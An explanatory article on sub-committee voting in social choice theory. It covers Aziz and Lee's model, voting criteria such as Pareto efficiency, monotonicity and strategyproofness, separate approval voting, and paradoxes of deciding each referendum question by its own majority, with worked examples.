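# Sub-committee voting: filling several committees in one vote, and the criteria used to compare the methods

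## What is sub-committee voting, and which kinds of vote does it include?

In sub-committee voting (SCV), the same voters fill several groups of seats in a single election, and each group has its own candidates. For example, a club might elect a board of three women and two men, with every member voting on both the women's and the men's seats. A town might have its residents choose a finance committee and a planning committee on one ballot paper. SCV is a topic in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision.

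The UN General Assembly holds an election of this kind every year, when it renews about a third of the Human Rights Council and each region has its own seats. In October 2026 it elected four states from Africa, four from Asia-Pacific, two from Eastern Europe, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Western Europe and other states, according to Xinhua's *15 states elected as members of UN Human Rights Council* (2026). All 15 ran unopposed, so the vote decided very little. The October 2023 election had the same regional split, according to the General Assembly's record, but voters had a choice. Five African states received votes for four seats: Malawi got 182, Côte d'Ivoire 181, Ghana 179, Burundi 168 and Nigeria 3, according to UN News (2023). A fifth African state could not have won another region's seat, however many votes it received.

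### The model

Haris Aziz and Barton Lee (2017), in *Sub-committee Approval Voting and Generalised Justified Representation Axioms*, gave the setting its name and its formal definition. An SCV election consists of:

- a set N = {1, ..., n} of voters;
- a set C of candidates;
- a partition of C into ℓ candidate subsets C_1, ..., C_ℓ, so that every candidate belongs to exactly one of them;
- a quota k_j for each subset C_j, which is the number of winners to choose from it (the quotas add up to k);
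- the preferences of each voter.

An outcome W is a set of k candidates made up of sub-committees W_1, ..., W_ℓ, where each W_j contains exactly k_j members of C_j. In this technical sense, the three women and two men on the board form two sub-committees, even if they never meet separately.

Suppose six women and five men stand for that board. There are 20 ways to pick three of the six women and 10 ways to pick two of the five men, which makes 200 possible boards. Without the quotas there would be 462 ways to pick five people from eleven, so the quotas rule out more than half of them. Aziz and Lee's full definition also allows probabilistic outcomes, in which each candidate wins with some probability and the probabilities within C_j add up to k_j, but their results concern outcomes in which every candidate either wins or loses.

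### Familiar votes as special cases

Several kinds of vote that social choice theorists used to study separately are SCV elections with some of the numbers fixed in advance.

| Kind of vote | Candidate subsets | Quotas | Candidates per subset | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-winner voting | one | k = 1 | any number | electing a mayor |
| Electing one committee | one | any k | any number | a board with no reserved seats |
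| Public decisions | any number | every k_j = 1 | any number | a shared menu with one dish per course |
| Multiple referenda | any number | every k_j = 1 | exactly two | a ballot of yes/no propositions |
| Committee with gender quotas | two | for example 3 and 2 | any number | the board of three women and two men |

*Voting in Combinatorial Domains* (Lang and Xia, 2016) describes a group that must agree on a menu with one first course, chosen from soup, salad and quiche, and one main course, chosen from beef, salmon and tofu. Each course is a candidate subset with a quota of one, so there are nine possible menus. Theorists call this kind of problem public decision making. *Fair Public Decision Making* (Conitzer, Freeman and Shah, 2016) defined it with a model in which each person attaches a number to every option. This gives more information than a ballot of approvals, but the outcomes have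 the same structure.

Referenda fit the SCV model if each proposition is treated as a pair of candidates, "yes" and "no". On the day of the 2012 presidential election, Californians voted on 11 propositions, which in SCV terms is 11 subsets, 22 candidates and 2,048 possible outcomes. A person who votes against a proposition approves the candidate "no", so if the proposition fails, she has an approved winner, just as a supporter would if it passed.

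Dividing objects among people is a less obvious case. Conitzer and colleagues turn each object into an issue with one option per person, so choosing option i gives the object to person i. If three heirs divide ten paintings, there are ten candidate subsets of three candidates each. An heir who cares only about her own share would approve "this painting goes to me" for the paintings she wants and nothing else.

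SCV supposes that the same voters decide everything, so it covers some elections for several public offices but not others. It fits the offices that one state elects as a whole, such as governor and attorney general, where each office is a subset with one seat. American voters also often choose a president, a senator and a member of the House on the same day, as *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?* by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker points out. Those three offices do not fit, because the whole country elects the president, a state elects the senator and a district elects the House member.

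A general model lets us apply results for SCV to its special cases. A rule that always meets a criterion in SCV also meets it in committee elections, referenda and every other special case in the table, provided the criterion still makes sense there. Impossibility results carry over from the special cases to SCV. For example, if no rule can always satisfy a criterion in votes on two yes/no questions, then no rule for SCV can always satisfy it either.

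### Approval ballots and the measure of satisfaction

Aziz and Lee define SCV for many kinds of preferences but study only approval ballots, in which voter i submits the set A_i of candidates she approves. The set may contain candidates from all the subsets or from a single one, and it may hold more or fewer names than there are seats. Real elections sometimes cap the number of approvals, often at the number of seats, but Lackner and Skowron (2022) report in their textbook *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* that it is typically better not to.

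Aziz and Lee give two reasons for restricting attention to votes with only two grades. First, people in many natural settings do sort options into acceptable and unacceptable. Second, theorists disagree about whether a voting procedure may ask people how strongly they prefer one thing to another, especially when the decision concerns public goods. With only two grades, the dispute largely goes away. If a voter ranks all her approved candidates equally, above all the others, numerical scores would add no information about single candidates, because any two numbers with the higher one on the approved candidates express the same preferences. Lackner and Skowron add that ticking names takes much less effort than ranking a long list.

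An approval ballot is simple, but it does not distinguish a candidate the voter dislikes from one she has never heard of. It also does not let her express preferences about combinations of candidates. For example, California's Propositions 30 and 38 in 2012 both aimed to raise taxes for education, and some voters may well have wanted one of them but not both. Such a voter cannot express that preference on her ballot, which is one source of the paradoxes that arise when a separate majority decides each question.

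Approvals of single candidates do not yet say how much a voter likes a whole outcome. The usual assumption is that she counts. Her satisfaction with W is the number of winners she approves:

u_i(W) = |A_i ∩ W|

*A Generalised Theory of Proportionality in Collective Decision Making* (Masařík, Pierczyński and Skowron, 2023) uses this definition for a wide class of elections that includes sub-committee voting. The idea goes back to the Danish astronomer Thorvald Thiele, who proposed a family of voting rules in the late 19th century. Under these rules, a voter's contribution to the score depends only on how many of her approved candidates win.

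Counting a voter's approved winners assumes more than the ballot itself does, because it treats every approved winner as worth the same to her. In participatory budgeting, where residents vote on how to spend public money, researchers typically assume instead that a voter's satisfaction from an approved project equals its cost, as Skowron (2026) notes in *A General Theory of Proportionality with Additive Utilities*. Under that assumption, a £100,000 park gives a supporter as much satisfaction as twenty £5,000 benches, whereas under counting the benches are worth twenty times as much as the park. Aziz and Lee do not always count across the whole outcome either, since one of the two scoring rules they consider gives a voter extra credit when her approved winners are in different sub-committees.

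In a referendum, a voter with no opinion on a proposition can approve both "yes" and "no", or neither. Both ballots express indifference between the two results, but the first always adds one to her count of approved winners and the second adds none. A rule that gives more weight to voters who have won little so far could therefore treat a voter who approves both differently from one who approves neither on the remaining propositions, even if their opinions are identical. Anyone who applies SCV to referenda has to decide whether a blank answer means approving both or neither.

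### What the model assumes

The candidate subsets must not overlap, so the model cannot handle some ordinary requirements. *Electing a committee with dominance constraints* (2019) describes an organisation that wanted a committee balanced by both region and specialist skill. Suppose a committee of two must contain one northerner and one southerner, and also one lawyer and one accountant. Either a northern lawyer and a southern accountant or a northern accountant and a southern lawyer would qualify. Splitting the candidates into four subsets, one for each combination of region and skill, does not solve the problem. The quotas would have to fix the number of northern lawyers in advance at zero or one, and either choice rules out one of the two acceptable committees.

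Quotas in SCV are also exact, whereas many real diversity rules set a range, such as at least two women and at least two men on a board of five. Masařík and colleagues handle ranges by giving each group a lower and an upper quota, and SCV is the special case where the two are equal. In small cases, a few SCV elections cover the whole range. The board above has either three women and two men or two women and three men, so its possible outcomes are those of two SCV elections combined. With six women and five men standing, that makes 200 + 150 = 350 possible boards. The number of SCV elections to combine grows quickly, though, when there are many groups with wide ranges.

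Costs are harder to fit into SCV. Aziz and Lee mention participatory budgeting as an application, and SCV suits a city that funds, say, two parks and three road repairs. But in the standard version that Skowron describes, the city can fund any set of projects whose total cost is within the budget. If the budget is £10,000 and the projects cost £10,000, £5,000 and £5,000, it can fund the large project or both small ones. The number of winners then depends on the vote, so no quota can fix it in advance.

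Some uses of SCV also assume that the sub-committees are about equally important. This may not hold, since a resident may care more about a seat on the finance committee than one on the planning committee. The basic definition of SCV does not require the assumption, and it even lets a voter decline to compare candidates from different subsets. The assumption enters when someone adds up approved winners across subsets, or treats a win in one sub-committee as compensation for a loss in another. Aziz and Lee acknowledge in a footnote that any demand for representation across all sub-committees implicitly treats them as comparably important. This seems reasonable for the women's and men's seats on one board, where all five members have the same vote. It is much less plausible for a ballot that combines a constitutional amendment with the naming of a bridge.

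Finally, the model is static, meaning voters decide on all the sub-committees at once. Aziz and Lee remark that their criteria also apply to the results of votes held one after another, since the criteria depend only on ballots and winners.

### A small election

*Sub-committee Approval Voting and Generalized Justified Representation Axioms* (Aziz and Lee, 2018), the conference version of the paper, gives an example with six voters (n = 6). The first candidate subset, C_1 = {a, b, c, d}, has two seats (k_1 = 2), and the second, C_2 = {c1, c2, c3, c4, c5}, has one (k_2 = 1), so k = 3. The candidate c in C_1 is unrelated to c1 to c5. There are 6 × 5 = 30 possible outcomes. The table lists the ballots, and its two right-hand columns give each voter's satisfaction with two of those outcomes.

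| Voter | Ballot | Approved winners in {a, b, c3} | Approved winners in {a, b, c5} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {a, c1} | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | {a, c2} | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | {b, c3} | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | {b, c3} | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | {b, c4} | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | {c, d, c5} | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 7 | 6 |

The outcome {a, b, c3} contains the candidates with the most approvals in each subset. In C_1, candidate b has three approvals, a has two, and c and d have one each. In C_2, c3 has two and the others have one each. No other outcome has a total of 7 approvals. But {a, b, c3} includes none of the three candidates voter 6 approves.

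The outcome {a, b, c5} gives every voter exactly one approved winner, and it is the only one of the 30 outcomes that gives every voter at least one. Candidate a is the only one that voters 1 and 2 both approve, and the single seat in C_2 cannot satisfy both of them, so a must win. Candidate b is the only one that voters 3, 4 and 5 all approve, and c3 would leave out voter 5, so b must win too. These two fill C_1, so the last seat must go to c5 to give voter 6 an approved winner. Voters 3 and 4 each get one fewer approved winner than they would if c3 took that seat.

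## By what criteria are voting rules usually judged?

In the small election above, {a, b, c3} gives the voters more approved winners in total, while {a, b, c5} gives every voter at least one. Which is better depends on what people want from an election. Social choice theorists state these goals precisely as criteria, also called axioms.

Some criteria apply to a single outcome and can be checked from the ballots and the winners. Others apply only to a rule, because they compare its results in two or more elections. For example, a criterion may concern how the result would change if a voter approved one more candidate.

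An outcome criterion becomes a rule criterion if we require the rule's outcome to meet it in every election. For example, justified representation entitles large groups with a shared favourite to some representation. Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014) proved in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* that at least one committee meets this criterion for any set of ballots. But they found that several prominent rules sometimes elect a committee that fails it.

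In some elections, no outcome can meet a given criterion. Suppose three voters rank the candidates a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b. Two voters prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. If the criterion is that no majority should prefer another candidate to the winner, every possible winner fails. Theorists then either weaken the criterion until some outcome always meets it, or apply it only to elections where some outcome can meet it.

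### Equal treatment of voters and candidates

**Anonymity** means that the outcome stays the same if voters exchange ballots. It rules out dictators and extra votes for the chair. It applies unchanged to SCV, since the same people vote on everything.

**Neutrality** means that if two candidates swap places on every ballot, they swap places in the result. Quotas violate this. Suppose a board must have three women and two men, and the third most popular woman has 30 approvals while the third most popular man has 50. She wins a seat and he does not. If they swapped all their approvals, she would still win and he would still lose. Neutrality in SCV can therefore only cover swaps between candidates in the same subset.

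Lackner and Skowron point out that a rule cannot both be neutral, meaning that it treats all candidates alike, and always return exactly one committee. For example, if there is one seat and every voter approves only a and b, a neutral rule has to return a tie. The usual remedy is to fix an order of the candidates in advance, perhaps by lot, and use it only to break ties.

### Pareto efficiency

An outcome is **Pareto efficient** if no other feasible outcome gives some voter more approved winners and no voter fewer. Choosing an inefficient outcome means passing up a gain for some voters that would harm no one. The comparison covers only feasible outcomes because quotas may force the election of candidates nobody approves. For example, if the board must include two men, two men win even if no voter approves any of the men standing.

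Sub-committees can each be efficient on their own without being efficient together. Suppose three voters fill two seats, one from {p, q} and one from {r, s}. Voter 1 approves p and s, voter 2 approves q and r, and voter 3 approves q and s. If p and r win, voters 1 and 2 have one approved winner each and voter 3 has none. Replacing only p with q would take away voter 1's only approved winner, and replacing only r with s would take away voter 2's. But making both changes leaves voters 1 and 2 with one approved winner each and gives voter 3 two.

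Some respected rules are not Pareto efficient. Monroe's rule assigns voters to winners in groups of nearly equal size and maximises the number of voters assigned to someone they approve. Lackner and Skowron describe an election with two seats and 24 voters: two approve {a}, one approves {a, c}, one approves {a, d}, ten approve {b, c} and ten approve {b, d}. The committee {a, b} gives every voter exactly one approved winner. But only four voters approve a, so splitting the voters into two groups of 12 assigns at least eight of them to a winner they don't approve. Monroe's rule elects {c, d}, because only the two voters who approve just a are then assigned to someone they don't approve. Those two voters are worse off than under {a, b}, and nobody is better off.

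### Monotonicity

A rule is **monotone** if extra approvals never make a winning candidate lose. Without this property, a supporter could harm a candidate by voting for her. With several winners, we can also ask whether extra approvals could harm a group of candidates. Lackner and Skowron give an example with eight voters and three seats for a step-by-step version of Proportional Approval Voting (PAV). PAV elects the committee with the highest total score, where a voter with x approved winners contributes 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/x. In the example, a, c and f win at first. One voter then adds a and f to her ballot, and f loses its seat to b. Her approval moved a into the first seat, which changed how the rule counted the other voters' ballots for the remaining seats.

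**Committee monotonicity** means that adding a seat, with the ballots unchanged, should not remove any current winner. For example, an employer who finds money for a fourth interview does not want to cancel one of the first three. In SCV, the criterion requires that raising k_j by one removes no winner from C_j. A stronger version also requires that the winners in the other sub-committees keep their seats.

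Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues (2015) proved in *Properties of Multiwinner Voting Rules* that, for a single committee, a rule is committee monotone exactly when it ranks the candidates and elects the top k. Any rule that does this is clearly committee monotone. Conversely, if a rule is committee monotone, we can add seats one at a time and rank the candidates by the order in which they enter the committee.

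Committee monotonicity, which requires that winners keep their seats when the committee grows, is sometimes undesirable. Suppose two voters approve {a}, three approve {a, c}, three approve {b, c} and two approve {b}. For one seat, c is the natural choice because it has six approvals, while a and b have five each. For two seats, {a, b} gives all ten voters a winner they approve, while any pair that includes c leaves two voters with none. PAV elects c for one seat and {a, b} for two. Elkind and colleagues trace to the economist Duncan Black the idea that one seat should go to a centrist, but two may be better filled by a moderate from each side.

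The two goals do not always conflict. For ranked ballots, *Committee Monotonicity and Proportional Representation for Ranked Preferences* (Aziz, Lederer and colleagues, 2024) presents the first known rule that combines committee monotonicity with a classic form of proportional representation. The paper also shows that other fairness criteria, adapted from approval voting, are incompatible with committee monotonicity.

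### The Condorcet criterion

A **Condorcet winner** is a candidate whom a majority prefers to each rival in head-to-head comparisons. The Condorcet criterion says that a rule should elect such a candidate whenever there is one, since otherwise a majority would have reason to object. For committees, theorists have proposed several versions, which Aziz, Elkind and colleagues (2017), in *The Condorcet Principle for Multiwinner Elections*, compare:

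- Peter Fishburn required a majority to prefer the whole committee to every other committee of the same size.
- William Gehrlein required a majority to prefer each member to each non-member.
- Edith Elkind, Jérôme Lang and Abdallah Saffidine required only that no outsider be preferred by a majority to all the members at once. They called such a committee a Condorcet winning set.
- Aziz and colleagues' own version, local stability, lowers the threshold from a majority to roughly n/k voters, so that minorities can object too.

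Gehrlein's version can give every seat to a narrow majority. Aziz and colleagues imagine 1,000 voters who elect 10 of 20 candidates. If 501 voters rank them from c_1 down to c_20 and 499 rank them in reverse, the only committee that satisfies it is {c_1, ..., c_10}, the 499 voters' ten least favourite candidates.

Song, Nguyen and Lin proved in *A few good choices* (2025) that every election with ranked ballots has a Condorcet winning set of at most five members. Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang give a shorter version of the proof in *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority* (2026). They show that for any number t between 0 and 1, there is a lottery over the candidates such that, for each candidate, at most a share 1 − t of the voters have a probability above t of preferring that candidate to a random draw from the lottery.

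The next step is to draw five candidates from the lottery. A drawn candidate covers a voter if the voter ranks high everyone she prefers to that candidate. Each draw fails to cover a given voter with probability at most t, so all five fail with probability at most t⁵. Some set of five therefore leaves at most a share t⁵ of the voters uncovered. For any given outsider, a voter who prefers the outsider to all five is either uncovered or ranks the outsider high, so such voters make up at most 1 − t + t⁵ of the electorate. At t ≈ 0.67 this is about 46.5%, which is less than half. With four candidates, the same argument gives a bound of about 52.8%, which is more than half. It remains open whether the true maximum is three, four or five, according to *Condorcet Dimension and Pareto Optimality for Matchings and Beyond* (2026).

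In SCV, it makes sense to apply Gehrlein's version to each candidate subset separately, since a candidate from another subset could not take the seat. Approval ballots then remove the cycles. Voters who approve both c and d, or neither, have no preference between them, and among the rest, c beats d exactly when c has more approvals overall. If we count only voters who have a preference, the k_j most-approved candidates of C_j therefore win or tie every comparison with the other candidates in C_j.

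### Consistency, strategyproofness and computation

**Consistency** means that if two separate groups of voters would each elect W, they also elect W when they vote together. It would be odd if the east and west of a town both chose the same council but the whole town chose a different one. Rules that add up a score from each voter are consistent, because an outcome with the highest score in both groups also has the highest total. With ranked ballots and one winner, no rule that always elects a Condorcet winner is consistent.

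In SCV, if east and west agree on the finance committee but not on the planning committee, their overall outcomes differ, so consistency does not apply. One could also require the whole town to keep the finance committee they agree on, but a rule that scores all the sub-committees together, such as PAV, may not meet this requirement.

**Strategyproofness** means that no voter can get more approved winners by submitting a ballot other than her sincere one. Voters then don't need to guess how others will vote, and those who guess well gain no advantage. Of the 13 rules for approval ballots that Lackner and Skowron compare, only the one that elects the k most-approved candidates is strategyproof. Stronger results show that strategyproofness conflicts even with weak forms of proportional representation.

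Finally, a rule should be **computable in polynomial time**, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the election. Checking every outcome soon becomes impractical, since two subsets of 50 candidates with ten seats each already give about 10²⁰ outcomes. Computing the winners under PAV or Monroe's rule is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists for either unless P = NP. Lackner and Skowron report that it is computationally hard to tell whether a given committee is Pareto efficient, although there is a quick way to find one that is.

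### A full test: separate approval voting

That quick way extends to SCV. **Separate approval voting** elects the k_j most-approved candidates in each subset C_j, with ties broken by an order of the candidates fixed in advance. Let s(c) be the number of voters who approve c. Counting the approvals of the winners voter by voter or candidate by candidate gives the same total:

Σ_i |A_i ∩ W| = Σ_{c ∈ W} s(c)

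The quotas fix how many winners come from each subset, and the choice in one subset does not limit the choice in another. Choosing the k_j candidates with the highest s(c) in each subset therefore maximizes the total.

An outcome with the maximum total is Pareto efficient, because any outcome that gave some voter more approved winners and no voter fewer would have a higher total. The converse does not hold. In the small election above, {a, b, c5} is also Pareto efficient, but its total is 6, against 7 for {a, b, c3}.

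The rule is also strategyproof. A voter's approvals in one subset do not affect the others, so we can consider a single subset C_j. Suppose an insincere ballot gave her more approved winners there than her sincere one. The number of seats is fixed, so switching to the insincere ballot must make some candidate x she truly approves win and some candidate y she does not approve lose. This means y finishes ahead of x under her sincere ballot. But that ballot already gives x her vote and withholds it from y, so changing it cannot raise x's count or lower y's. The tie-breaking order stays the same, so y must still finish ahead of x, which is a contradiction.

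The proof assumes that the voter likes all her approved candidates equally. If she approves both a and b but likes a better, and the two are close rivals for one seat, she may do better by approving only a. Lackner and Skowron also mention experiments in which voters with such finer preferences seemed to use rules of thumb, sometimes poor ones, to decide whom to approve.

Separate approval voting also meets the other criteria. It is anonymous, and neutral within each subset except when it breaks ties. An extra approval can only help a candidate, an extra seat goes to the next candidate in line, and its results are consistent. It passes Gehrlein's test in each subset, and computing it requires only counting and sorting.

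Suppose 100 voters elect the board of three women and two men from six women and five men. Sixty voters approve women w1, w2 and w3 and men m1 and m2. The other 40 approve w4, w5, w6, m3, m4 and m5. Electing the candidates with the most approvals gives the 60 voters all five seats and leaves the other 40 with no winner they approve. Electing w1, w2, w4, m1 and m3 instead would give the larger group three winners and the smaller group two, in proportion to their sizes, but the winners' total approvals would fall from 300 to 260.

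Adding sub-committees does not help the minority. If the town filled 20 of them on one ballot and the same 40% of voters lost in each, those voters would still win no seats. Even a majority can lose every seat if it splits its vote. For example, if 40 voters support one slate and 30 support each of two rival slates, the 40 win every seat.

### What the committee is for

Whether this counts as a defect depends on the purpose of the election. Theorists usually distinguish three purposes: finding the best individual candidates, covering as many different voters as possible, and representing groups in proportion to their size. Lackner and Skowron illustrate them with 100 voters and three seats, where 66 voters approve {a, b, c}, 33 approve {d} and one approves {e}. The table shows a rule suited to each purpose. The Chamberlin–Courant rule maximises the number of voters with at least one approved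 winner.

| Purpose | Rule | Elects, for example | Committee monotone | Strategyproof | Polynomial time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidates | most approvals | {a, b, c} | yes | yes | yes |
| Covering voters | Chamberlin–Courant | {a, d, e} | no | no | not unless P = NP |
| Proportion | PAV | {a, b, d} | no | no | not unless P = NP |

For Elkind and colleagues, which criteria a voting rule should meet depends on the purpose of the election. An employer drawing up a shortlist wants committee monotonicity, and if two applicants are almost equally good, she should usually interview both or neither. An airline choosing a few films for a flight should take at most one of two similar films, so that there is something for everyone. A parliament also needs each member to represent about the same number of voters, which does not matter for films.

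These categories overlap. *What Voting Rules Actually Do* (2025), a data-driven comparison of rules, groups them by purpose but calls this grouping subjective. It notes that researchers have described Chamberlin–Courant as both diverse and proportional.

Voting rules can also be judged by the decisions the elected committee later makes. Skowron (2016), in *What Do We Elect Committees For?*, models a committee that votes on a series of issues, and judges it by how often its decisions match what the voters want. When each voter cares about a single issue, his analysis favours Chamberlin–Courant-style rules if the committee must be unanimous, like a jury. If it decides by majority, the best rule counts a voter as satisfied when she approves at least half of the members. If one randomly chosen member settles each issue, electing the candidates with the highest scores works best. Sub-committees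 filled on the same ballot may decide in different ways, so the best rule for one may not be the best for another.

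## What goes wrong when each question is decided by its own majority?

In a referendum with several propositions, each one normally passes if more people vote for it than against it. Social choice theorists call this rule **issue-wise majority**. It is separate approval voting applied to yes/no questions, so it is simple to count, strategyproof and Pareto efficient. But the proof of efficiency assumes that each voter cares equally about every issue, which may not be true. Even when it is, most voters can lose on most of the issues.

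### An outcome that nobody voted for

Suppose three voters decide three issues. Their ballots are 110, 101 and 011, where 1 means yes and 0 means no.

| Voter | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Every proposition passes by two votes to one, so the outcome is 111, although nobody voted yes to all three. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker named this problem in *The Paradox of Multiple Elections* (1998). The paradox occurs when the winning combination matches the fewest ballots, or ties for the fewest. Here 111 ties with four other combinations at zero.

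The paradox can be more extreme with more voters. In one of their examples, 13 voters fill three offices. A Republican president, a Democratic senator and a Democratic representative each win by 7 votes to 6, but that is the only one of the eight possible combinations that nobody chose. In another, 11 voters decide four propositions. Two voters cast each of the ballots 1110, 1101, 1011 and 0111, and three cast 0000. Every proposition passes by 6 votes to 5, so 1111 wins although nobody voted for it, while its opposite, 0000, gets more votes than any other combination.

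The paradox cannot occur with two yes/no issues if everyone votes on both. If more than half of the voters are on the winning side of each issue, at least one voter is on the winning side of both.

The three-voter example is closely related to the majority cycle described earlier, which is known as Condorcet's paradox. Suppose three voters rank the candidates a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b, and each is asked whether a is better than b, whether b is better than c, and whether c is better than a. Their answers are 110, 011 and 101. A majority answers yes to each question, but no consistent ranking allows all three. Brams and colleagues prove that every majority cycle produces a paradox of multiple elections in this way. The converse holds for three alternatives but not for more.

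When there are many propositions, the paradox is easy to find in real ballots but means little. Brams and colleagues examined about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County in November 1990, when California voted on 28 propositions. Nobody had voted for the combination that won in the county. But 28 propositions allow about 268 million combinations, so more than 99% of them were bound to get no votes.

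Smaller cases are more informative. Three of the 1990 propositions were environmental bond issues, and majorities in the county accepted the first and third and rejected the second. Fewer than 6% of voters chose that combination, while 26% voted for all three bonds and 25% voted against all three. In 1993 the US House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and the NAFTA trade agreement, although only 18% of members voted for both.

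Even so, the voters may have no reason to complain. In the three-voter example, each voter wins on two of the three issues, and no other outcome gives the voters as many wins in total. Whether 111 is a bad outcome depends on how much each voter minds losing on the other one.

### An outcome that everyone would swap for its opposite

Now suppose each voter cares three times as much about the issue she loses as about either of the others. The table shows, for each voter, the total weight of the issues that go her way.

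| Voter | Ballot | Weights on issues 1, 2, 3 | Satisfaction with 111 | Satisfaction with 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 1, 1, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 101 | 1, 3, 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 011 | 3, 1, 1 | 2 | 3 |

All three voters prefer 000 to 111, so the majority outcome is not Pareto efficient. Each would give up two wins on minor issues for a win on the issue she cares about. This preference holds for any weight above 2 on that issue.

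Benoît and Kornhauser (2009), in *Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral*, describe the same situation in a local election for sheriff, judge and fire chief, with three voters and two candidates for each post. Each winner has two thirds of the votes, and each voter has voted for two of the three winners, so the result looks unusually popular. But if each voter cares mainly about the post where her candidate lost, all three would rather have the three losing candidates.

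### Separable and non-separable preferences

A voter has **separable** preferences if her preference on each issue stays the same however the other issues turn out. Voters who add up weights, as in the table above, always have separable preferences. But we can infer rather little from separability alone about how a voter ranks whole outcomes. If her favourite outcome is 110, she must prefer 110 to 111, and 111 to 011, because the better outcome in each pair matches her ballot on one more issue and is otherwise the same. She need not prefer 111 to 000, because 111 matches her ballot on issues 1 and 2 while 000 matches it on issue 3, and her ranking depends on which of these matters more to her.

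Preferences are non-separable when the issues interact. Suppose a city votes on three projects but can afford only two without raising a tax that everybody hates. Each of three voters wants a different pair of projects, so they vote 110, 101 and 011. The ballots and the outcome, 111, are the same as before, but now 111 is every voter's last choice.

Lacy and Niou (2000), in *A Problem with Referendums*, found that when preferences are non-separable, majority voting on each issue can fail to choose a Condorcet winner among the outcomes. It can also choose a Condorcet loser (an outcome that loses to every other in head-to-head votes) or an outcome that is worse for everyone than any alternative. They report a real instance from an internet vote.

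When preferences are non-separable, it is also unclear how to vote sincerely, as with California's two tax measures in 2012, so it isn't very surprising that issue-by-issue voting does badly. Benoît and Kornhauser assume separable preferences throughout, which makes their negative results stronger.

### When is issue-by-issue voting efficient?

Issue-wise majority is efficient when all issues have equal weight, but not in the example with weights of 3 and 1. The efficiency proof fails there because the voters disagree about which issue matters most.

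To see this, suppose all voters share the same weights, with weight w_j on issue j. The total satisfaction of the voters is then

Σ_j w_j × (number of voters who agree with the decision on issue j)

If all voters give the issues the same weights, each issue adds to the total its weight times the number of voters who agree with the decision. Siding with the majority on each issue makes every term as large as possible, so issue-wise majority maximises the total and is efficient for the same reason as separate approval voting. The weights can differ between issues, as long as all voters share them. In the example, each voter put her heaviest weight on a different issue, so the total can't be split into a shared weight times a number of voters for each issue.

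Brams and colleagues show that, with three issues, deciding each by majority gives the same result as a points system for whole combinations. Each ballot gives 3 points to its own combination, 1 point to those that differ on one issue, −1 to those that differ on two, and −3 to the exact opposite. A city that decides three propositions separately is in effect using these points, whether or not they match its voters' preferences.

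*Pareto efficiency in multiple referendum* (Çuhadaroğlu and Lainé, 2012) identifies the widest range of separable preferences under which issue-wise majority is always efficient. If each voter's ballot is her unique favourite outcome and the range meets a mild richness condition, this range is essentially the equal-weight case, where voters rank outcomes by the number of issues that match their ballots. These preferences become a negligible share of all separable preferences as the number of issues grows. The richness condition has to exclude electorates whose voters all share the same unequal weights, since issue-wise majority is efficient for them too.

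Özkal-Sanver and Sanver (2003), in *Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting*, study voting rules that guarantee efficiency, meaning that the outcome is efficient for all separable preferences that fit the ballots. They assume that there are at least two voters and two proposals, and that every voter has a definite opinion on each proposal. They prove in their first theorem that a rule guarantees efficiency if and only if it always picks a combination that at least one voter voted for.

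The proof generalises the example above. If some voter voted for the outcome, it is her favourite, so any change would make her worse off. If nobody voted for it, every voter disagrees with it on at least one issue. If each voter cares most about an issue on which she disagrees, everyone prefers the exact opposite outcome.

The second theorem concerns anonymous rules that decide every proposal by the same method, such as majority or a two-thirds threshold. With three or more proposals, or an even number of voters, no such rule guarantees efficiency. For two proposals and an even number of voters, let half vote 10 and half vote 01. Both proposals have the same number of yes votes, so the rule must accept both or reject both, and nobody voted for either. For three proposals and five voters, the ballots 101, 101, 110, 011 and 010 give each proposal three yes votes, so the rule must accept all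 three or reject all three, and again nobody voted for either. The result still holds if a rule can declare a tie on a proposal. With two proposals and an odd number of voters, majority voting is the only anonymous rule of this kind that guarantees efficiency.

Benoît and Kornhauser's *Only a dictatorship is efficient* drops anonymity and allows a different method for each seat. Voters have strict, separable preferences, each seat has at least two candidates, and the rule fills each seat using only the voters' rankings of that seat's candidates. If there are at least three seats, or two seats with at least three candidates for one of them, the only efficient rule is a dictatorship, in which one voter fills every seat.

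Sharing the power among several dictators doesn't work either. Suppose voter 1 decides issue 1 and voter 2 decides issue 2, and their ballots are 10 and 01. The outcome is then 11. If each cares more about the issue the other decides, both would prefer 00.

These theorems apply directly to sub-committee voting with one seat per subset. They prove that bad cases exist for every such rule, but Özkal-Sanver and Sanver leave open how often these cases arise. A rule could avoid them by asking voters for weights, but voters would then have a reason to exaggerate, which is why strategyproof rules for separable preferences don't use weights.

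### Anscombe's and Ostrogorski's paradoxes

Efficiency is a weak criterion, since an efficient outcome can still disappoint most voters. In 1976 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that most voters can be outvoted on most issues. Suppose five voters care equally about three issues and cast the ballots in the table. The other columns count the issues on which each voter agrees with each of three possible outcomes.

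| Voter | Ballot | Agrees with 111 | Agrees with 000 | Agrees with 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 010 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 001 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 111 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 111 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | | 9 | 6 | 8 |

Each proposition passes by three votes to two, so the outcome is 111. Yet voters 1, 2 and 3 each lose on two issues out of three. In a final vote between 111 and 000, they would choose 000 and win. This does not contradict the efficiency result, because voters 4 and 5 would lose on all three issues under 000.

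The example also describes an election between two parties. One party promises 111 and the other 000, and people vote for the party they agree with on more issues. The second party wins, although on each issue most voters side with the first.

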